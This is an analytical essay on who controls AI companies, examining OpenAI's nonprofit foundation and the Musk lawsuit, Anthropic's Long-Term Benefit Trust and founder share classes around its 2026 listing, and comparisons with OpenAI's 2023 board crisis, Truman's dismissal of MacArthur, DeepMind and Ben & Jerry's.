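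A stock market listing would shrink the Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI by adding new shares, but it would not change the Foundation's Class N rights. As the stake falls, a smaller proportion of the other stockholders has to agree to remove a director. In May 2026 OpenAI was preparing to list by the end of the year at a value of up to $1 trillion, but by September the reported date was 2027 or sooner. Some dilution may already have happened. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) had valued the whole company at $852 billion in May, which would make the stake about 23 percent. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing.

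### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, and in August 2024 he sued it for breach of charitable trust, among other claims. OpenAI's lawyers answered that a donor has no right to enforce a charity's purpose. California once left such enforcement to its attorney general alone, but in 1964 the state's Supreme Court let trustees and others with a "special interest" sue as well, partly because attorneys general can't watch every charity. On January 15, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk qualified as a donor, even though the money had passed through intermediaries. She left the question of whether he had attached conditions to his gifts for trial.

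The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The charitable trust claim had a three-year limit, so it was late if Musk knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. Musk said he had learned the full extent of the change only in 2023. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called it a substantive decision about a competitor who had saved up his claims to use as a weapon. Musk called it a technicality and announced an appeal, as The Decoder (2026) reported.

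The ruling on who may sue gives charities a second group of outside enforcers, their donors, but members of the public who never donated still cannot sue. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages over several years, and the verdict showed that a donor who waits to see where such stages lead may run out of time to sue. No court has yet decided whether any of OpenAI's changes was lawful.

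### Why the plan failed, and whether the same could happen elsewhere

The attorneys general probably did the most to stop the 2024 plan. OpenAI named them when it explained its reversal, and Jennings's office claims to have prompted the reversal. Both had reasons to stress the officials' role, since OpenAI was writing to one of the officials whose consent it wanted and Jennings was announcing a success. But their account also fits OpenAI's incentives. It needed both officials to say they would not object, because few investors would pay full price for shares in a company that a state might sue to restructure. Musk's suit and the campaigners made the risk of a state lawsuit more believable, and the threat of a takeover may have made nonprofit control more attractive to the directors.

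None of this depended on a law about AI. OpenAI could not safely complete the change without the agreement of officials whom its owners and managers had not chosen and could not replace. Critics of private divisions of power say that such an outside check is usually missing. But charity law does not guarantee that officials will use their power to intervene. They had the same authority in 2019, when the nonprofit moved nearly everything it had into a company, and the move went ahead.

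The attorneys general could not act the same way against a lab that has never been a charity, such as Anthropic or xAI. They could still sue it for deceiving customers or breaking a safety law, but those suits would not address who controls the company. Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. That remedy is for extreme cases, and a company that changes its voting rules under section 242 is using its powers as the statute allows.

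Such a lab would have little reason to volunteer for an agreement like OpenAI's, because OpenAI made its promises in exchange for a clearance that other labs don't need. A founder who wanted this kind of supervision could instead give a charity the controlling shares before there were investors to object.

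## Who can override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a similar arrangement, but with a trust instead of a charity. In 2021 it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early funding round. In 2023 it turned the committee into the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which holds special stock that lets it elect directors. No attorney general supervises the trust the way Delaware's supervises the OpenAI Foundation, so its independence depends on who can change its powers. Anthropic rewrote its charter in September 2026 and again for its stock market listing that November.

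### How the trust got its majority

Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes a plan for the trust to elect one of the company's five directors, then two, then a majority of three within four years. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the website AI Lab Watch, dates the second and third steps to July and November 2024. The third step could have waited until May 2027, but fundraising brought it forward. A commenter on the post quotes a charter passage that set this step for eight months after the company had raised $6 billion, if that was sooner.

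The trust filled its seats much more slowly than it gained them.

| Date | Seats the trust could fill | Directors in office whom it had elected |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 (planned) | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| October 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3 |

The Trust's first appointee to Anthropic's board, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, joined about eight months later than planned. The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The Trust had been entitled to appoint a majority for 17 months by then.

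Kreps left in May 2026, and his seat was still empty when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the board in early October. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He therefore had the casting vote for about five months on a board that the trust was entitled to control. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

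### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is still a trustee. The other original trustees included Jason Matheny, who runs the research organization RAND, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

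Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other current trustees. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat is empty. Anthropic had announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a specialist in law and international affairs, as a trustee, but he no longer is one.

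All four are distinguished, but unlike Christiano, none made a career in AI safety research. Anthropic still describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise.

Trustees serve one-year terms. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that trustees can renew their terms without limit and that the sitting trustees make appointments by majority vote. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who neglects the work or disagrees with the others.

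The company also has a say in these choices. Under the 2023 terms, as Morley and colleagues explain, the trustees had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. The final prospectus requires them to notify the board's nominating and governance committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires all members of such a committee to be independent directors, but an executive can serve on Anthropic's because the trust elects most of the board, which makes Anthropic an exempt "controlled company", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

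### What the trustees can't decide

The trust chooses directors and gives advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's registration statement expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They don't approve models, training runs or safety policies. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. Under the September charter, that power was indirect. The company had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, and the trust could then press its directors to vote against those actions or replace the directors.

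According to loops, those actions included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. The earlier charter gave the trust five calendar days to react to a sale of half or more of the voting power, which is very little time for part-time trustees to study a deal, agree on a response and find new directors if necessary.

These warnings are also aimed at outsiders who might acquire Anthropic or its models. An executive who used an unreleased model for personal ends inside the company would not be transferring it, so the trustees would have to ask to find out. They can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but Morley and colleagues add that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The request also goes to the company, so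 the people answering it might work for that executive.

### The routes around the trust before 2026

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a major change to the trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the trust can elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders makes the change without the trustees.

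They gave no figures for the third route, so nobody outside could tell how strong the trust was. A year later, AI Lab Watch got the charter from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds, which stockholders could meet in either of two ways.

| Requirement | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred |
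| Or one combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |
| And the board | 75% of directors | 75% of directors |

Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, and Series A was the 2021 round. The combined vote excluded the trust's own stock and the non-voting stock.

The trust's strongest protection was the requirement that 75 percent of the board approve any change weakening it. On a board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the three chosen by the trust. But this protection depended on the trust filling its seats. In late 2024 the board had four directors, and the trust had elected only one of them, Kreps. If the charter counted only directors in office, the other three could have given the board's approval without him.

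The same post questioned whether the trust had any real power. Its author worried that stockholders might be able to override the trust easily, that the company might use its right to enforce the trust agreement to bully the trustees, and that the charter or the agreement might contain other problems. The trust had also elected its first director months late. The author later worried less about the override and the right to enforce. On a second look, the override thresholds seemed reasonable, and an outside adviser said that the right to enforce was a normal feature of Delaware law that mattered only if trustees broke the rules, though the author had not confirmed this. The author still objected that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which could contain other ways to bypass the trustees.

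The charter was also hard to interpret. One clause seemed to let stockholders change the trust's rights with enough votes, while another seemed to forbid any weakening of the trust as long as its stock existed. The post's author could not reconcile the two clauses.

### What the charters of September and November 2026 changed

According to loops, the September charter had no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. Loops concluded that any remaining override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not yet public.

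The September charter also reduced the investors' influence. Voting preferred stockholders elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Earlier versions required either that director or 61 percent of the board to approve matters on a confidential list. The September version dropped this rule, though a separate agreement with investors may have kept some of it.

The listing changed much more. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to protect its leaders, who had never had extra votes, from outside shareholders. The next month, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, sets out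 five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
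| T | The trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |

Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. The seven co-founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the group leaves out Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder.

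Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. By those figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and they would keep their 50.1 percent even if they gave away almost all of that stake. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent.

Anthropic's stated reason is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), another copy of a Reuters report. Anthropic may be right about these seven people, but Class F protects whatever they decide, including a decision to abandon the mission.

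Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits that give him this power.

### Three votes under the new charter

Suppose again that stockholders have 1,000 votes on general matters. The founders' single share has 501 of them, and all the Class A shares together have 499.

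The general vote elects three of the seven directors. Of every 1,000 votes, the founders control 501 and Class A holders have 499, so a candidate the founders oppose loses even with every Class A vote. Any four of the seven founders can decide how the 501 votes are cast. If no majority of the founders agrees, their votes split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. A candidate with 300 of the 499 Class A votes would then get about 300 of the founders' 501 and win. Class A holders can therefore elect a director over a founder's objection only when the founders are divided.

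The trust fills the other four seats, and stockholders have no vote on them.

Changing an ordinary charter clause normally takes a board resolution and a majority of the general vote. The founders have the 501 votes needed, but they elect only three directors and can't remove the trust's four. If those four vote together, they can refuse to propose the amendment. The founders can also reject any amendment the board proposes. This is a real division of power, much stronger than the safety panel in the earlier example, where a chief executive with 510 votes could replace the whole board in a day. But it depends on all four trust seats being filled and on the trust's directors being willing to oppose the founders.

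The trust's separate class vote lets it block a direct attempt to take away Class T's powers. The founders couldn't override that block even with all 1,000 votes. They would need a provision already written to work without the trustees.

The old 85 percent threshold shows how the founders' share would affect an override by general vote. With votes divided as they are now, 85 percent is 850 of 1,000 votes. The founders have 501, so they would need 349 of the public's 499, or about 70 percent. The public could not reach 850 without the founders, so only the founders could start such an override.

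### Founders and employees together

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists among his ten main conclusions that the founders will largely run the company through Class F and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. He thinks they wouldn't need the public to do so.

He is probably right. Anthropic created Class E for votes on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. An employee vote on whether to override the trust would fit both descriptions. The company has also planned for the possibility that Class T will disappear or pass to someone who isn't bound by the mission. KSL quotes the filing's reason for such plans, which is to "preserve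 long-term flexibility if circumstances change." Directors would then still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. The company wouldn't need a plan for Class T disappearing if that couldn't happen, although the trustees could also end the class by consent, without being overridden.

Mowshowitz's conclusion omits the share of employees who would have to agree. An 85 percent requirement would be a strong barrier, but a bare majority would be a weak one in a company whose staff own a lot of its stock.

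If he is right, the founders still can't overrule the trust alone. Employees have sometimes acted independently of their leaders, and Anthropic's staff are probably more interested in AI safety than most stockholders are. They could refuse to join the founders in a plainly self-serving attempt to override the trust. But such an attempt is most likely when the trustees want to slow the company down, and then employees and founders both stand to lose money. Employees may also trust executives they know more than trustees they have never met. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. According to Rijo, employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E stock, so those who quit in protest and join another lab can't vote against the founders.

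### The trust's fourth seat

The trust also needs another party's approval for one of its four seats, a requirement added in the final prospectus, according to Zinner.

Four seats out of seven give the trust a majority of one. If the other party withholds its approval and the fourth seat stays empty, the trust and the general vote have three directors each. Under the September charter, the chief executive would have broken the tie. If the November charter kept that rule, whoever approves the fourth director could give Dario Amodei the casting vote by finding fault with every candidate.

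How much this weakens the trust depends on who holds the approval power. An independent body could use it to keep out unqualified people. If the founders or the chief executive held it, the trust would securely control three seats but have to bargain for its majority.

### The trust agreement becomes public

Anthropic has now published the trust agreement. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the October 26 filing. Four days earlier, the Wall Street Journal still described the trust's terms as undisclosed, and loops had asked for them earlier that month.

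Stockholders, reporters and lawyers can therefore check Mowshowitz's reading against the text, which nobody outside could do with the trust between 2023 and October 2026. The listing also makes later changes harder to hide, because a listed company generally has to report a charter amendment to the Securities and Exchange Commission within days. By contrast, xAI's loss of its benefit status went unnoticed for months. People who want to object to a change in the agreement will hear about it in time, although publication doesn't make the agreement harder to change.

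### When the founders leave

Class F ends once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, fewer people control the 501 votes as founders leave. If the remaining founders decide by majority, control takes four people when all seven remain and two when three remain.

After that, the Class A holders elect the three general directors. KSL reports that the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. On a board of seven, only two or three seats would then come up for election in any year. This slows a hostile takeover, but it also means the public would wait years to replace all three of the directors it elects.

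The trust's stock has no expiry date, so the trust would become the most powerful body in the company once the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point, but says it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." If overriding the trust requires the founders' votes, their departure might also make an override impossible. The trustees would then be very hard to remove, which is Fried and Reiter's complaint about self-appointed guardians. The quality of the trustees will matter much more then than it does now, and the trustees will be choosing one another every year.

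### The February 2026 change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic made one of its most criticized decisions without amending its charter. It dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause work on more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. That commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023.

Such a policy is far easier to revise than a charter because changes don't require a stockholder vote and no class of stock can block them. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust, so the trustees had a right to be heard but no veto. They also had influence through the directors they had elected, but those directors did not become a majority of the board until April.

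Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors carried on, and it took the same position when it went public. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators even if its competitors don't, but wants limits on the pace of development to apply across the industry. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own AI research.

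This is a serious argument. If a careful lab stops and three less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful lab loses its influence over the others. A pause clause in the charter might have forced Anthropic to stop when doing so helped nobody.

Critics answer that Anthropic is helping to create the race it cites as its reason. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

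Anthropic could have made its promise to pause more binding by putting it in its charter, with a class vote for the trust, but it chose to keep the promise in a document that the board could rewrite. Recruits who had joined because of the promise had little recourse when the board withdrew it.

From April 2026 the trustees had elected a majority of the board, and they could still have replaced directors who supported the change. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan were all still on the board in October. The trustees may have agreed with Anthropic's reasoning or thought the issue too small for such a drastic step. Removing directors is a crude way to influence a policy, but the trust's only milder power is to give advice.

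### What investors lost and what insiders gained

The listing moved power from investors to insiders. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for its investors so that their views would be "directly represented on the board into the future." The general vote now fills that seat, and the founders have a majority of that vote. Before the listing, investors could also, in principle, have joined a supermajority against the founders' wishes. Now no general vote can pass without the founders unless they disagree among themselves. Anthropic warns Class A holders in its registration statement that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes or elections.

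Amazon and Google lost less because their shares already had no votes. Zinner puts their stakes after the listing at 14.6 and 13.4 percent, which together make up more than a quarter of the company. Both also have contracts to supply Anthropic with computing power, and Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not. He doesn't claim that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

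Investors can now sell their shares easily and read the trust agreement. More of them can also sue over how the directors balance profit against the mission, because Delaware's $2 million threshold for listed companies now applies. At the November 20 closing price, $2 million is about 22,500 shares.

Investors' strongest remaining check on Anthropic is its need for their money, and for now that check is weak. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the accompanying private stock sale, and Mowshowitz counts another $131 billion that it already had. About $71 billion of its spending commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, so it can go for some time without asking investors for more. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion, so it will probably have to raise money again unless its profits grow very fast. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic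 adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance.

This arrangement is an improvement for people who worry mainly that investors will push a lab to cut corners, because the founders can ignore a bad quarter and have promised to give away most of their wealth. Whether it satisfies people who worry about insiders depends almost entirely on the trust. Its four directors can dismiss Dario Amodei however the founders vote, while Elon Musk faces no comparable check at SpaceX.

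Investors used to share the power to override the trust, but on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees now hold it without them. Investors were poor guardians of the mission, since they gain when the trust is overridden, but they had a reason to resist an executive who used the company for personal ends. If the trustees tried to stop such an executive today, the executive's co-founders and staff could decide together whether the trust kept its power to do so.

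## Whether a formal power holds when it is used

The directors elected by Anthropic's trust have the formal power to dismiss Dario Amodei, but a dismissal might not last. The legal authority to make a decision is different from the practical power to get people to act on it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its clear legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but he was back within five days.

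### Five days at OpenAI

The board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair), Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or a warning. Three other directors had left earlier that year, so Sutskever and the outsiders held four of the six votes. Because the nonprofit controlled the company, these four could also dismiss its chief executive.

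On Friday, November 17, they told Altman on a video call that he was fired. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, had almost no warning. Brockman and three senior researchers quit the same day.

On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was now in doubt. The directors agreed in principle to resign and take Altman back, then let the deadline pass.

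Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati and other executives also wanted Altman back. The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch.

On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. OpenAI's employees threatened in a public letter to join them unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised everyone a job. Eventually 745 of the 770 employees signed. Sutskever signed too and apologized for his part in the dismissal.

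Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal, and Altman returned under a new board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. In exchange for the old board leaving, Altman accepted an outside review, and he and Brockman did not regain their seats at first.

That review ended in March 2024. It attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board. OpenAI published no full report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

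In sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He had written a memo of more than 50 pages at the outside directors' request, based largely on material from Murati. He thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced, and he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He also recalled Toner telling executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

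Toner may have been right about the law, since the directors' duty was to the mission, not the company's survival. They could have refused to resign and kept control of whatever was left. But Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's models, so if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have supervised very little of the work it was meant to.

### Which pressures came from private ownership

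| Pressure on the board | Would a body without private owners face it? |
|---|---|
| Employees stood to lose money on their shares | No |
| Investors wanted Altman back | No, though donors or a government can also apply pressure |
| Microsoft offered the staff jobs | Yes if its staff can quit, but rarely from a rival able to hire all of them at once |
| Staff were loyal to Altman | Yes |
| The board did not explain itself | Yes |
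| The interim chief executive sided with Altman | Yes |

Employees are free to move to a rival partly because a California statute voids nearly all agreements that stop them from working for a competitor. Private ownership also meant there was a rival to join. Microsoft had the money and the computers to take on a whole lab, and good reason to do so after investing billions in the lab's work.

Nobody can say how much of the revolt was about money, because employees with valuable shares could also have liked Altman or resented a board that wouldn't explain itself. The number of signatures on the letter probably overstates how many people would have left. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and nobody had to resign for the threat to work.

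In June 2017 Travis Kalanick, chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned under pressure from large investors. More than a thousand employees, under a tenth of the staff, petitioned for his return, but he did not get his job back. He had much less staff support than OpenAI's chief executive, and investors opposed him rather than backing him. Companies routinely replace chief executives without a revolt, so the OpenAI case shows that a board is in serious trouble when investors, senior managers and nearly all the staff oppose it at once, not that boards are generally powerless.

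### Truman dismisses MacArthur

President Harry Truman also handled a dismissal badly. In April 1951 General Douglas MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces in Korea and the occupation of Japan. He wanted to extend the war to China and had repeatedly contradicted Truman's policy in public. On April 11 Truman relieved him of all his commands. The White House feared the news would leak and called reporters in at 1 a.m., so MacArthur learned of his dismissal from a radio report before the official message reached him.

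Polls found that most Americans opposed Truman's dismissal of MacArthur. Some Republicans in Congress talked of impeaching Truman, and enormous crowds welcomed MacArthur home. But MacArthur had handed over his commands to General Matthew Ridgway without resistance and left Japan five days after the dismissal.

The law made obedience likely. Officers have a duty to obey lawful orders, and the president's right to choose commanders was not in serious doubt. Under the military law of the time, a court-martial could impose the death penalty for willfully disobeying a superior's lawful command. Unlike an OpenAI engineer, a soldier who disliked the order could not resign that week.

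No other organization could lawfully have hired MacArthur's staff and divisions either, and they could not have fought for long without Congress's money and the Army's supplies. MacArthur used his popularity to go into politics, but he could not take the army with him.

Truman had also prepared better than OpenAI's board. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had agreed beforehand to MacArthur's dismissal and defended it at Senate hearings that spring. Ridgway, who replaced MacArthur, was already commanding the ground forces in Korea and did not try to bring him back. OpenAI's directors chose an interim chief executive who, within two days, was working to bring Altman back.

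The comparison is also weaker because the two orders were unpopular with different groups. Truman's was unpopular mainly with voters and politicians, who did not have to carry it out, while the OpenAI board's was unpopular with the employees whose work the board needed. Truman's case therefore doesn't show what American soldiers would have done if 97 percent of them had wanted MacArthur to stay.

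Legal duty and severe penalties don't always produce obedience. In April 1961 four retired French generals and several regiments seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algerian independence. Their attempt collapsed within days, partly because many conscripts refused to follow them. Soldiers had to decide for themselves which orders were lawful, but the law made clear who was entitled to command and what those who joined the revolt risked.

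### DeepMind asks its owner for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders later tried to negotiate some legal independence from Google, partly because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on the outcome. DeepMind had proposed options including a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

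DeepMind's leaders were asking for a formal power rather than using one, and Google could refuse. Google owned the company and supplied its money and computers, and DeepMind had no separate board with a right to insist. DeepMind's researchers could quit, as OpenAI's could, but no investor was offering to move the whole lab. The founders would have had much more leverage before the sale, when Google still needed their signatures.

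DeepMind has since become more closely tied to its owner. Google merged it with another of its AI teams in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive. Google described this as a move to an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Three engineers, speaking anonymously, said that the lab was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend." Three people are a small sample, but their account fits the lab's earlier history.

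Independence might not have made DeepMind safer from its own insiders. A parent company can dismiss a lab chief who misuses a model, whereas an independent DeepMind would have needed some other body to do that. But that check depends on the people who control the parent, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

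### Ben & Jerry's and a promise of perpetuity

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's secured written protection before its sale to Unilever in 2000. According to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief filed with former directors, Unilever's lawyer later said the deal stood out because it was perpetual: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

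Ben Cohen, one of the founders, filed the merger agreement in court with the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022). The agreement created an eleven-member board made up of the chief executive, one director chosen by Unilever's American subsidiary, two chosen by a company called Meadowbrook Lane, and seven "Class I" directors who would choose their own successors. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could stop the chief executive from changing products, marketing or the use of the trademark. Unilever controlled finance and operations, made the final decision on the annual business plan, and chose the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board.

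As sole stockholder, Unilever's subsidiary had to elect the candidates the directors chose. It could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors requested it in writing.

The arrangement mostly worked for two decades. Van den Hoek (2025) called the directors' control of board seats "surprisingly resilient" in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*. The owner's response changed as the disagreements got more serious.

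| Period | What the independent directors wanted | What the owner did |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | To keep a Vermont factory open | Dropped the plan to close it |
| 2021–22 | To stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank | Accepted this at first, then sold the local rights to a businessman who would continue sales |
| 2024–25 | To publish statements on Gaza and President Trump | Blocked them, according to the directors; Unilever denies censorship |
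| 2025–26 | To keep their seats and choose their successors | Changed the rules on who could serve |

The factory affected one part of one subsidiary, but the West Bank decision hurt Unilever itself, because several American states sold or restricted their holdings of its stock in response. Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's sued in July 2022 to block the sale of the local rights. The judge declined to stop the sale. In a December 2022 settlement, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, but the sale stood.

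In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a new company, Magnum, which became the owner of Ben & Jerry's. By late January 2026, six of Ben & Jerry's eight remaining directors had gone, and the two left were linked to the owners. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that new nine-year term limits, applied retroactively, ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal.

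Magnum argued that it had not removed anyone. It said that some directors had become ineligible because they had served too long, and others, including Mittal, because of misconduct or a breach of policy (ConfectioneryNews, *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle*, 2026). The merger agreement bars "ineligible" directors, but its definition covers only people who were on the board when the parties signed in 2000, and mainly those who tried to obstruct the sale. Magnum therefore needed new eligibility rules, which it could add by changing the bylaws without amending the agreement. The directors say that these changes broke the agreement.

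The directors then found that they had little right to sue. Food Online had reported in April 2000 that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. The Class I directors apparently were not among those two. Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* reports that Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of ten claims and part of an eighth on August 21, 2026. He held that neither the Class I directors nor the company's charitable foundation could sue on the company's behalf.

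*Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) reports that Castel acknowledged the board's authority and the limits on its right to sue were "in tension". The directors had argued that reading the agreement this way would make their rights depend on the owner policing itself. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments, so a court may yet find that Magnum broke the agreement, but by then the old board will have been long out of office.

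Days after the ruling, the company announced Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte as new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said that the company had added them improperly, while its spokesperson said that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors may be independent-minded, but they know what happened to the last group that opposed the owner.

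Magnum has some grounds for calling the old board a poor guardian. In September 2026 it accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. If the accusations are true, they support Fried and Reiter's complaint about self-appointed guardians, but they leave open whether the owner should decide which guardians are unfit.

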